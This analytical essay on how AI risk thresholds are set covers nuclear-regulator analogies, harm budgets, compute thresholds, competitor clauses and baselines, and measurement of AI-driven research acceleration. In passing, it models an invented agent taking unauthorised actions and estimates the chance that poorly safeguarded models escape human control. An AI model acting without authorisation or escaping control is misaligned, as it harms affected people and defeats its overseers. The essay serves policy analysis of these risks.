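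The NRC also had few failures to measure at each plant, since safety equipment rarely fails, so it blends each plant's record with the industry's. If the industry's record is given the weight of 1 failure in 1,000 starts, and a plant has 1 failure in 50, the plant's raw rate is 2% but its blended rate is (1 + 1) / (1,000 + 50), or about 0.19%. An AI company with a few hundred test runs of a new version could blend them with results from similar systems, but the blended rate would understate how often a much worse version fails until it had failed many times.

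Two further rules correct the index where the risk calculation alone gives odd results. If a plant's equipment is very important, one failure more than expected could be enough for a white result, so the NRC caps the contribution of the most significant failure at 5 in 10 million. Equipment that matters little could fail repeatedly without the index reaching one in a million, so the NRC also sets a maximum number of failures, whatever the calculated risk. System C in the table above needs a maximum of this kind.

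Early NRC guidance leaves four conditions to inspectors because the index can't assess them: several components failing at once, failures with a common cause, faults that routine tests don't reveal, and failures of parts that don't actively operate. At least the first two are correlated failures, which the harm budget can't handle either. The index also depends on the quality of each plant's risk model, and NRC's *PRA Quality for MSPI* records the work of a task group set up to settle questions about those models before the index came into use.

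Common risk limits may be less useful for a safer design. NRC comments on extending the index to the AP1000, a newer reactor, discuss a proposal to keep those limits. The proposal acknowledges that limits based on past performance statistics may be more valuable for the AP1000 because it has a larger margin. Its equipment could presumably get much worse before the reactor crossed a risk limit. In 2026 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, recommended abolishing the index, according to an NRC meeting summary.

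The importance figure is the hardest part to copy for AI. A nuclear engineer can calculate how much one pump contributes to the chance of core damage, because the plant has a fixed design and decades of records on its parts. Nobody has a comparable model of how much an agent's filter contributes to the chance of a disaster.

### A common floor for AI

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts to build the AI equivalent. Anterola and colleagues use "harmonization" to mean a common minimum, measured in a shared way, that leaves each company free to be stricter. For misuse, they start from expected harm, which is the number of attacks per year multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the damage it does if it succeeds. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

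For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues divide an estimated $500 billion of yearly losses among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much AI adds to each. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attacks a year, with each success costing $4 million. In their calculation, a model like Mythos Preview adds 10% more attacks, and 60% of the additional attacks succeed, so the extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of what open public access allows. This is the harm-budget formula solved for the safeguards instead of the model. The $1 billion figure comes from Californian law, where it applies to the damage from a single incident, and they use it only as a rough yardstick for a yearly total.

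In the threshold Anterola and colleagues propose, a model reaches the lowest level if it completes the 32-step network attack even once, within 100 million tokens and with a fixed test setup. No model had done this before 2026. The threshold doesn't use the dollar figures, and they say the lowest level would stay the same even if the harm estimates changed.

The estimates differ little from one model to another. A model that never completes the attack is already estimated to add $49.9 billion, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. Nearly three quarters of the Mythos Preview figure comes from low-skill crime such as phishing. A company that applied the $1 billion yardstick literally would have had to restrict models well before any model completed the attack.

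The rung's statistical rule is also flawed. It requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the interval Anterola and colleagues specify, a single success in any number of runs puts the lower end above zero. The rule therefore requires only one successful run, and its strictness depends on how many runs the evaluators make. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing every run if there are ten, but only a 10% chance if there are 45. Anterola and colleagues say that evaluators must fix the number of runs in advance, but they don't give a number.

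They acknowledge other gaps. They chose the parts of the $500 billion to add up to that total, which could itself be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They have no measurements of how well vetting customers keeps criminals out. Two ways of estimating the chance that a large intrusion succeeds give 60% and 8.4%. They also leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. Even if that help cancelled out all the low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain, so their conclusion about public access would still hold, but their conclusion about vetted access depends on the guesses.

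Anterola and colleagues propose no operational threshold for biological weapons. The three companies they compare use similar words for the lower level of danger, but no existing test combines coverage of the whole path from idea to attack, room at the top of its scale, and confirmation by independent groups. Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people plan come closest to such a test. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under a warning level of 2, but Anthropic reported no margins of error. There are also no modern cases from which to estimate how often a sophisticated attack would succeed. Anterola and colleagues say a threshold would need expert estimates for each stage, combined by simulation, with the increase concentrated in the physical stages that hold attackers back now.

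Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so they base its threshold on the speed of progress. The threshold is crossed when progress runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

None of these floors would bind anyone yet. Outside evaluators could run the network test today, but no authority can make every developer take it. California can penalise a company for breaking the company's own framework, but not for missing a shared floor.

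### Training compute as a common threshold

Legislators already have one common threshold, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to measure and known before the model exists. Maldonado surveys the current thresholds in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶, and California reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

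A US executive order set the higher line, 10²⁶, in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above this line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. All of them would also exceed the European line, which is ten times lower.

The threshold covers more and more models, but it also misses some that it was meant to cover. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today is above the European threshold, but an equally capable model next year would take 0.7 × 10²⁵ and fall below it. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs and keep much of its ability for a fraction of the computation. Newer models also do more of their computation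 while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

The EU allows for some of this. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can amend the threshold as methods and hardware improve. But the rebuttal uses a rolling baseline, because it compares a model with whatever is most advanced at the time. Suppose a frontier model in 2026 could help with a serious cyberattack. By 2028 it may be far behind newer models, and its developer may have a good case for exemption, although the model can still do everything it could in 2026. It may be less dangerous by then if defenders have caught up, but its distance from the frontier is not evidence that they have.

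Maldonado wants a definition that follows capabilities and keeps the regulated group small. Following capabilities is sensible, but it doesn't imply that the group should be small. If 200 models can each contribute to a disaster, a definition that covers only the top ten misses the other 190. Compute is more useful as a filter for deciding which developers must test their models. If the compute threshold is too low, some developers will run unnecessary tests, but regulators can use the results to decide which models need restrictions.

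### Targets from the record, limits from harm

A company can reasonably set its target from its own record. A target is meant to improve the system, and the record shows its starting point and roughly how fast it can improve. An agent at 1.0% can aim for 0.5%, and one at 3% can aim for 1.5%. Both targets are useful, even though the second agent would still be much worse than the first after meeting its target.

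A limit protects people outside the company, and harm to them is just as bad if the system used to be worse. If every agent may go up to twice its own baseline, an agent with a baseline of 3% may reach 6%, while a more careful competitor's agent with a baseline of 0.2% may reach only 0.4%. A company could also get a higher limit by taking its first measurement on a rough early version.

Basing the limit on the whole market's record reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose nine agents have a rate of 1% and a tenth has 5%. A limit set at the mean plus two standard deviations would be 1.0% without the tenth agent and 3.8% with it, so one bad product nearly quadruples the limit for everyone. The NRC avoided this method for that reason when it set the edge of its green band, and generally chose a value that about 95% of plants already met. A few bad plants have little effect on such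 a value, though it would still loosen if most of the industry got worse.

The NRC uses such figures from past performance only to set the first threshold, which triggers a closer look. Where the data allow, it bases the higher thresholds on risk. For unplanned emergency shutdowns, white starts above 3 per 7,000 hours of operation because few plants had more. Yellow starts above 6 and red above 25 because, according to risk models, those rates would raise the yearly chance of core damage by about one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 respectively. Some indicators have no red threshold, and some have no yellow one either, because the NRC found no link to risk from which to calculate them. It relies on inspection in those cases.

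The regulator has itself mixed up the two kinds of value. In 1999 it raised the edge of the green band for two cooling systems from 1.5% to 2.0% of time out of service, to match the industry's goals for 2000. It raised the edge for emergency power from 2.5% to 3.8%, to allow two-week outages (two weeks is 3.8% of a year). A year later it reviewed new data and reversed all three changes.

Even if a budget of 10 harmful events a year is a guess, it is a claim about harm that the people exposed can dispute, unlike a limit of "twice January's rate". Limits based on harm often do rest on guesses. Even the NRC had no official number for unacceptable risk, and it borrowed the one in 100,000 from its guidance on permanent changes to plants. The guesses for AI are much rougher, and in biology Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce one at all.

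The invented agent shows how far a limit based on a system's own record can diverge from one based on a harm budget. Suppose the agent does a million tasks a year and one in a thousand of its unauthorised actions causes real harm. At January's rate of 1.0%, it would take 10,000 unauthorised actions a year and cause 10 harmful events, which is the whole budget. The company's limit of 2% would allow 20 harmful events. If customers triple their use, the rate must be no higher than 0.33% to stay within the budget, but the limit based on January's record is still 2%.

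A limit based on harm can also be too loose for day-to-day use, as with the AP1000. If the agent's rate falls to 0.1% while its harm-based limit is 0.33%, the rate could triple without anyone having to act. The company therefore also needs an alarm level below the limit, based on the agent's own recent record.

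## Should a new model be compared with a world without AI or with existing models?

The harm budget includes every harmful event that a system causes. Nobody can estimate that total for biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so developers usually ask how much a new model adds to the risk that would exist without it. This added risk is called the model's *marginal risk*, and its size depends on whether the model is compared with a world without AI or with existing models.

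*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London research non-profit GovAI, contrasts marginal risk with *absolute risk*, which is the total risk. Marginal risk takes less information to estimate. If a model makes each attempted attack twice as likely to succeed, it doubles the expected harm whether there are five attempts a year or five hundred, as long as it doesn't also encourage more people to try.

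Williams and colleagues list four possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses human performance in its tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier when it is broadly equivalent to an expert at complex, sustained tasks, and the third when it beats the most expert humans at most complex projects. Britain's AI Security Institute used a previous model as the baseline in 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

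### One model, five results

In a hypothetical trial, a developer asks people with basic training in biology to plan a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. With the new model's help, 40% of them succeed. The developer treats a rise of 10 percentage points or more over the baseline as dangerous.

| Baseline | Success rate | Difference made by the new model | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the tools of 2021 | 10% | +30 points | Yes |
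| Novices with the best AI model of 2023 | 18% | +22 points | Yes |
| Novices with the developer's previous model | 34% | +6 points | No |
| Novices with a competitor's current model | 38% | +2 points | No |
| Experts without AI | 60% | −20 points | No |

The developer could truthfully report any of these differences. A reader who sees only "+2 points" would not guess that a novice using the model is four times as likely to succeed as a novice in 2021.

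The baseline also determines how large the trial has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point difference, the developer needs about 30 people in each group. It needs about 1,000 per group for the 6-point difference and more than 9,000 for the 2-point difference. Trials with human volunteers are rarely that big, so a comparison with a competitor's current model will usually show "no significant difference" even when the models differ.

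### What a date fixes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two baselines that refer to 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The baseline for biological and chemical weapons is a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who has unlimited access to 2021 tools. The other baseline is in OpenAI's rule for choosing which dangers to track. A danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools (such as those available in 2021) and no frontier AI.

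The other date is 2024. A model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. (Measuring such a speed-up is a separate problem.)

Comparing a new model with the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2021, keeps the baseline from shifting as new models are released. If the model gives novices too much help by that standard, it still does two years later, even if six competitors then offer the same help. But this baseline doesn't account for other changes that affect the danger. Since 2021, laboratory supplies may have become cheaper, or suppliers may check their customers more carefully.

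OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold doesn't specify a baseline date. A model reaches the High level if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations. Once criminals use one AI model to get past a bottleneck, somebody could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists and that the next model therefore doesn't remove it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons but has a similar gap for cyber. Its lowest cyber tier covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which now include other AI models.

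A dated baseline is also hard to reproduce in a trial, because the control group has to work as people did in 2021. A developer can tell volunteers not to use chatbots, but each year fewer of them will never have used one. Volunteers who learned laboratory methods from a chatbot bring that knowledge into the control group, which makes the new model's help look smaller than it is, while those used to asking a chatbot may search the literature badly without one, which makes the help look larger. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

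Some volunteers will also break the rule, or get an AI-written answer they didn't ask for from a search engine. If a third of the control group in the invented trial effectively has the new model's help, the group's success rate rises from 10% to 20%, so the model appears to double a novice's chance of success instead of quadrupling it.

A developer could run a good control group once and reuse the result, although later volunteers would differ from the first ones in more than the model they use. The 2023 baseline is easier to rebuild, because a developer that has kept a 2023 model can still run it. The 2024 baseline for researchers is the hardest to rebuild, because OpenAI can no longer observe how its staff worked that year. It has to use records from 2024 or ask people how much slower they would be without AI.

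### Risk creep

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a *pre-AI* baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems, from a *post-AI* baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which kind of baseline applies.

The term "pre-AI" is a little imprecise. Alaga and Chen's example is a world with only 2023-level technology, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In the invented trial, moving the baseline from 2021 to 2023 removes 8 of the 30 points. A policy therefore needs to state the baseline year and the tools the baseline includes.

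Alaga and Chen worry most that developers will drift towards post-AI baselines. Each model could then look safe by itself while the danger from all models together became unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Suppose successive releases by several companies raised the success rate in the trial from 10% to 18%, 26%, 34%, 38% and now 40%. Each release added less than 10 points to what was already available, so none was dangerous by the developer's rule, but together they added 30 points.

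The arithmetic is the same as for the invented agent that got 10% worse with each version, but here no company has let its own standard slip. Each has added a small step to a baseline that its competitors raised, and a company that looks only at its own releases may never notice the total increase. The Forum also points out that one irresponsible developer can raise the baseline for everybody by releasing a risky model.

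The Forum also raises objections to a fixed baseline. Such a baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and a company may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum, whose members are the developers affected, leaves the choice open.

Its survey of members' policies shows that some developers use both approaches. In 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model was before safeguards, but it could reconsider the safeguards themselves if a competitor neglected its own. OpenAI's framework similarly uses a 2021 baseline in its threshold but takes competitors into account when deciding how to respond. A fixed date in the threshold therefore only partly protects against risk creep, because the developer may be allowed to do less about a model that still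 counts as dangerous.

### Competitor clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

| Developer | Reference to other models, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
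| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer's High or Critical model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the disaster would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
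| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research or existing tools, "such as internet search" |

The six cases differ in strength. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described when they might weaken a protection. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon built a comparison into their definitions of a dangerous model, though Amazon's wording may not refer to competitors. If two companies release equally capable models, Meta's definition, read literally, treats neither as critical, because the disaster could happen with either one alone.

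Most of these clauses were recent. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause. Google moved partly in the other direction when, in September 2025, it removed a line from February that said it might adopt its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones.

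The day after OpenAI published its clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and quoted the sentence in which OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements. The next sentence of OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

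Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. OpenAI doesn't repeat the four conditions there, so it is unclear whether the public would learn that a competitor's weak safeguards had influenced the decision.

OpenAI's clause appears to have still been in effect in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, but on September 1 it still assessed Astra under the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no competitor clause, but OpenAI says it will keep using the older framework alongside it.

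Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Williams and colleagues analysed, but both version 3.0 and July's version 3.4 have an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

OpenAI has recently described itself as becoming stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has paused internal training and held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't simply follow its least careful competitor, but it is the company's own account.

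### Three things a developer has to establish

To use a competitor clause properly, a developer has to know three things about the world, which it can only partly observe. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks explains how the developer would find these things out.

**The other model really is that capable.** Developers struggle to establish how capable even their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. For a competitor's model, a developer may have to rely on system cards and press releases, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, but this is not routine.

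OpenAI has treated its own models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which leads to more protection. But if a developer treated a competitor's model as dangerous whenever it couldn't rule that out, it would be allowed to protect its own model less. The developer therefore has to require strong evidence that a competitor's model is dangerous but accept weak evidence that its own is, which is the opposite of what its commercial interest would suggest.

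It is hard for a developer to show that another company's model has weaker safeguards than its own. Companies keep some protections secret, and outsiders can't infer all of them from how a model behaves. Two companies may also get the same protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to measure another company's well.

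**Lower safeguards would leave total risk about the same.** OpenAI allows no "meaningful" increase in total risk and Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to a "small" one, but neither gave an amount. Even if they had, the developer would have to work out how far it could reduce each safeguard before total risk rose by more than that amount. That depends on how people who want to misuse a model choose which one to use.

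### When the defence works

Competitor clauses have some justification. Safeguards cost money, take time and block some legitimate requests. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, safeguards burden the developer and its customers without making anyone safer. The developer might also lose customers to a less careful competitor, although Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers.

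Protection against theft shows why it can make sense to compare a new model with existing ones. Suppose a company spends heavily to stop criminals from stealing a model, and then a competitor publishes an equally capable one for anyone to download. The company still has commercial reasons to guard its model, but guarding it no longer does much to keep that capability from criminals. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice appears to accept comparisons with open models for these security measures. It is less clear whether the Code accepts them for safeguards that limit what a model will do.

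The effect of relaxing safeguards against misuse depends largely on whether attackers switch models. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse AI. One company receives 50 of these attempts and stops only half of them. The other companies receive the remaining 950 and stop 99%. They are considering relaxing their safeguards until they stop only 55%, which would still be a larger share than the first company stops.

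| Attackers at the careful companies who switch to the careless one | Successful attempts before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 500 |
| Half | 267 | 476 |
| None | 35 | 453 |

If all the attackers switch, the defence is right and the strong safeguards achieve nothing. If none switch, relaxing the safeguards raises the number of successful attempts about thirteenfold. Probably only some switch, since attackers may not know which model is easiest to misuse, or may find it awkward to run. For example, a free model that needs expensive hardware is no use to someone who has only a laptop. The condition that a developer must remain more protective than its competitor hardly restricts the careful companies in the lower rows, because they meet it throughout.

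#### More users

Accidents don't depend on attackers, so switching can't cancel them out. Suppose the careless company has 50 million users and its model causes 4 serious accidents, such as harm from bad medical advice, per million users a year. A larger company has 200 million users and causes 1 per million. Each causes 200 accidents a year. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards until it causes 3 per million, it still has the lower accident rate, but the total rises from 400 accidents a year to 800.

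Williams and colleagues give bad health advice and help with suicide as examples of such accidents. The objection is right, but it applies only partly to OpenAI's clause. The clause covers three areas of dangerous capability, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most harm from bad advice falls outside the clause. Loss of control is a better example, since it could be that severe and each additional poorly protected model adds another chance of it. If each such model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 2.0% with two models and 9.6% with ten. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

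#### Models in combination

A comparison between two models can also miss what people could do with both. Suppose an attack has two stages. A competitor's model gets through the first stage 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so it completes 8% of attacks (0.8 × 0.1). A new model has the reverse success rates and also completes 8%. The new model shows no improvement in the comparison, but an attacker who uses each model for its stronger stage succeeds 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt for the point that models used together can enable more harm than any one alone.

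To catch this, a developer has to let testers combine the world's available models, and compare what the testers can do with and without the new one. This is also a post-AI baseline, but it is more demanding than the competitor's score.

#### Many developers reasoning alike

A competitor clause treats other companies' safeguards as fixed, which they aren't if those companies have such clauses too. Once one company drops its safeguards, a second can cite it to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer slows the race but doesn't stop it, because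 OpenAI could meet the requirement with weak safeguards if the other developer's were even weaker.

They use an asbestos example to illustrate the legal problem. A worker is exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at its mine, so its marginal contribution was zero. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold all five operators liable. A developer that recognised a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection because of a competitor might be in an even weaker position, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

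### Different baselines for different decisions

Fixed and moving baselines measure different things, and developers run into problems when they substitute one for the other. A comparison with 2021 measures how much more a novice can do now than before chatbots, but it can't show whether withholding a particular model would prevent anything. Developers can learn that by comparing the model with existing ones, though this comparison can't show whether the present level of danger is acceptable.

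A pre-AI baseline is therefore better for deciding whether a model needs strong safeguards. Evidence about existing models can help in choosing which safeguards to use, for instance by avoiding spending on one that attackers can bypass by downloading another model. The developer should have to show that a safeguard has become useless, because the table of attackers shows how much harm can result from a wrong guess about whether attackers will switch models.

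The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information for others to check. That would keep a developer from being the first to lower its standards, but not from following another that already had.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. Anthropic's newer Risk Reports, published every three to six months, partly do this. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports are meant to give a candid picture of overall risk, including when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the risk that already exists. In the invented trial, such a report would give both the 30-point and the 2-point figures.

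Alaga and Chen also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. No developer can do that alone, since withdrawing its own model would lower the success rate in the trial only from 40% to 38%. Returning to 10% would require every company with a comparable model to act, and would be impossible if people had already downloaded one of those models.

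## Can a threshold be tied to the pace of AI progress?

A threshold can also apply to the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has one for how fast its models improve, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met this threshold. The reason for the threshold is that AI models now do part of the research that produces the next models. If this makes progress much faster, dangerous abilities may arrive before companies and governments have prepared for them.

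No single test measures the pace of AI progress, so Anthropic has to measure how much its models improved over some period, divide that by how much they used to improve, and work out how much of the difference AI caused. Reasonable people could make different choices at each step, and Anthropic is now so close to the threshold that whether it has crossed depends on those choices.

### What counts as a doubling?

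Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes two ways to meet the threshold. The company's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or the pace of AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably for reasons related to automated research.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a lower bar for automation. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that in spring 2025 Anthropic promised extra security for any model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, or that sped up AI development too much.

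Anthropic's current policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at baseline. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes the main passages. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to its research, and with the fastest progress it has seen over an extended period without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can apply the rule to a doubling it observes or to one it expects.

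Neither comparison sets a date for the baseline. One requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic's researchers would make progress without much AI. The other uses past progress, but Anthropic has to decide which periods count as unaided. Suppose its models improved by 14 points a year in 2024, by 20 in 2025 and by 28 now. If people produced the 2025 pace largely by themselves, the baseline is 20 and the pace has risen by a factor of 1.4. If AI was already contributing significantly in 2025, the baseline is 14 and the pace has doubled.

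A judgement about what caused a past speed-up can move the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that the 2025 speed-up came from factors other than AI. If that speed-up lasted long enough to count as "extended", it belongs in the baseline.

### Dividing two slopes

Anthropic tracks its progress with the AECI, its own version of an index that combines many test results into one number per model. To get the *slope ratio*, Anthropic picks a breakpoint in time, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the slopes:

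slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted the earlier line to eight models, ending with Opus 4.6, and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, which at that slope puts it roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, or less than one month ahead, which is within the margin of error.

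The ratio of current progress to baseline progress depends heavily on which period supplies the baseline. Suppose progress ran at 14 points a year and then doubled to 28. With the slow period as the baseline, the ratio is 2. Refitting the baseline over equal periods of slow and fast progress raises its slope to 21 and lowers the ratio to 28/21, or 1.33, even though the models are still improving by 28 points a year.

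If a fraction *f* of the baseline period already had the faster pace, a true acceleration of *r* appears as approximately

measured ratio = *r* / (1 + *f*(*r* − 1)).

| Baseline period | Average pace in the baseline | Measured ratio at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress only | 14 | 2.0 |
| 19 slow months and 4 fast ones | 16.4 | 1.7 |
| Equal amounts of both | 21 | 1.33 |
| Fast progress only | 28 | 1.0 |

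The second row resembles a real disagreement about dates. METR ended its baseline in October 2025 when it examined Anthropic's progress in the autumn of 2026. The baseline in the Opus 4.7 card runs up to Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026. If the pace doubled in October 2025, Anthropic's baseline included about four months of the faster progress, and a ratio based on it would be too low.

The last row shows that, with a rolling baseline, the measured acceleration disappears once the faster pace has lasted as long as the baseline period. Anthropic has avoided this so far. In the Opus 5 card, it still drew the trend from the models before Mythos Preview. The scores do shift slightly, because Anthropic recalculates all of them whenever it adds new models.

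### A jump or a faster pace?

A model can be far above a trend line even if progress has not sped up. Mythos Preview could have been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old pace from a higher level. Distinguishing such a jump from faster progress requires several later models, and until then the ratio depends on where the second line starts.

In an invented example, models improve by 14 points a year, reaching a score of 150 in January. The April model gains an extra 6 points, about as much as Mythos Preview did, and scores 159.5. Progress then returns to 14 points a year, with scores of 163 in July, 166.5 in October and 170 the next January.

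| Models used for the second line | Slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| January and April | 38 | 2.7 |
| January to July | 26 | 1.9 |
| January to the next January | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| April to the next January | 14 | 1.0 |

If the pace of progress had doubled for good, every row would give a ratio of 2. With a jump, the ratio starts high and falls as more models arrive, but if the second line leaves out the last old model, the ratio is 1.0 from the start. An analyst who tries several breakpoints and reports the one with the largest ratio will find an acceleration in almost any series that contains a jump.

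The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos. He thinks this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Anthropic calculates the ratio only from *frontier* models, meaning those that advance its best score. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower, so they leave the ratio unchanged. Both were on the old trend, but this is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up research, because they belong to a less capable line of models and much of the work on them may have predated Mythos Preview. Opus 5 was the first model in that line to score above the trend. Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and did not interpret this as a further acceleration.

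Opus 5 also shows how hard it can be to tell which model is at the frontier. It scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), the highest score Anthropic had measured, while Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Because the intervals overlap, Anthropic treated the two models as equal and left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation.

With errors of this size, a short series is not enough to distinguish a doubling from a smaller acceleration. An interval of about four points either side implies a standard error of about 2. Suppose two models released half a year apart differ by 14 points, a pace of 28 points a year. The standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval for the pace runs from about 17 to 39 points a year. If the baseline pace is 14 points a year, the new pace could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8 times the baseline. If the models were a full year apart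 and the pace was the same, that range would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.4 times.

This calculation treats the baseline as exactly known and the two errors as independent. Assuming independence may make the range too wide, since the models are scored on many of the same tests. But Anthropic gets its intervals by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the tests. For a simple average, that method gives intervals only half as wide as the usual ones, so the scores may be less certain than they look.

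In April 2026, Epoch AI, the research group whose index Anthropic adapted, looked for a change in the trend of four measures of capability. Three had accelerated around when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, a test called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests that this test may differ because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for recently. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to search reliably for a change in trend.

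### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Even a clear doubling in the slope would not meet Anthropic's threshold if it came only from the company hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that one such cause, faster growth in training compute, did not explain the acceleration.

Compute may still contribute a lot to progress. If it grows at the same rate before and after the breakpoint, it adds the same number of points a year to both slopes and can't explain the difference between them. Suppose that, in the invented figures, growing compute adds 7 points a year throughout. The total doubles from 14 points a year to 28 after the breakpoint, so the part that comes from research triples from 7 to 21.

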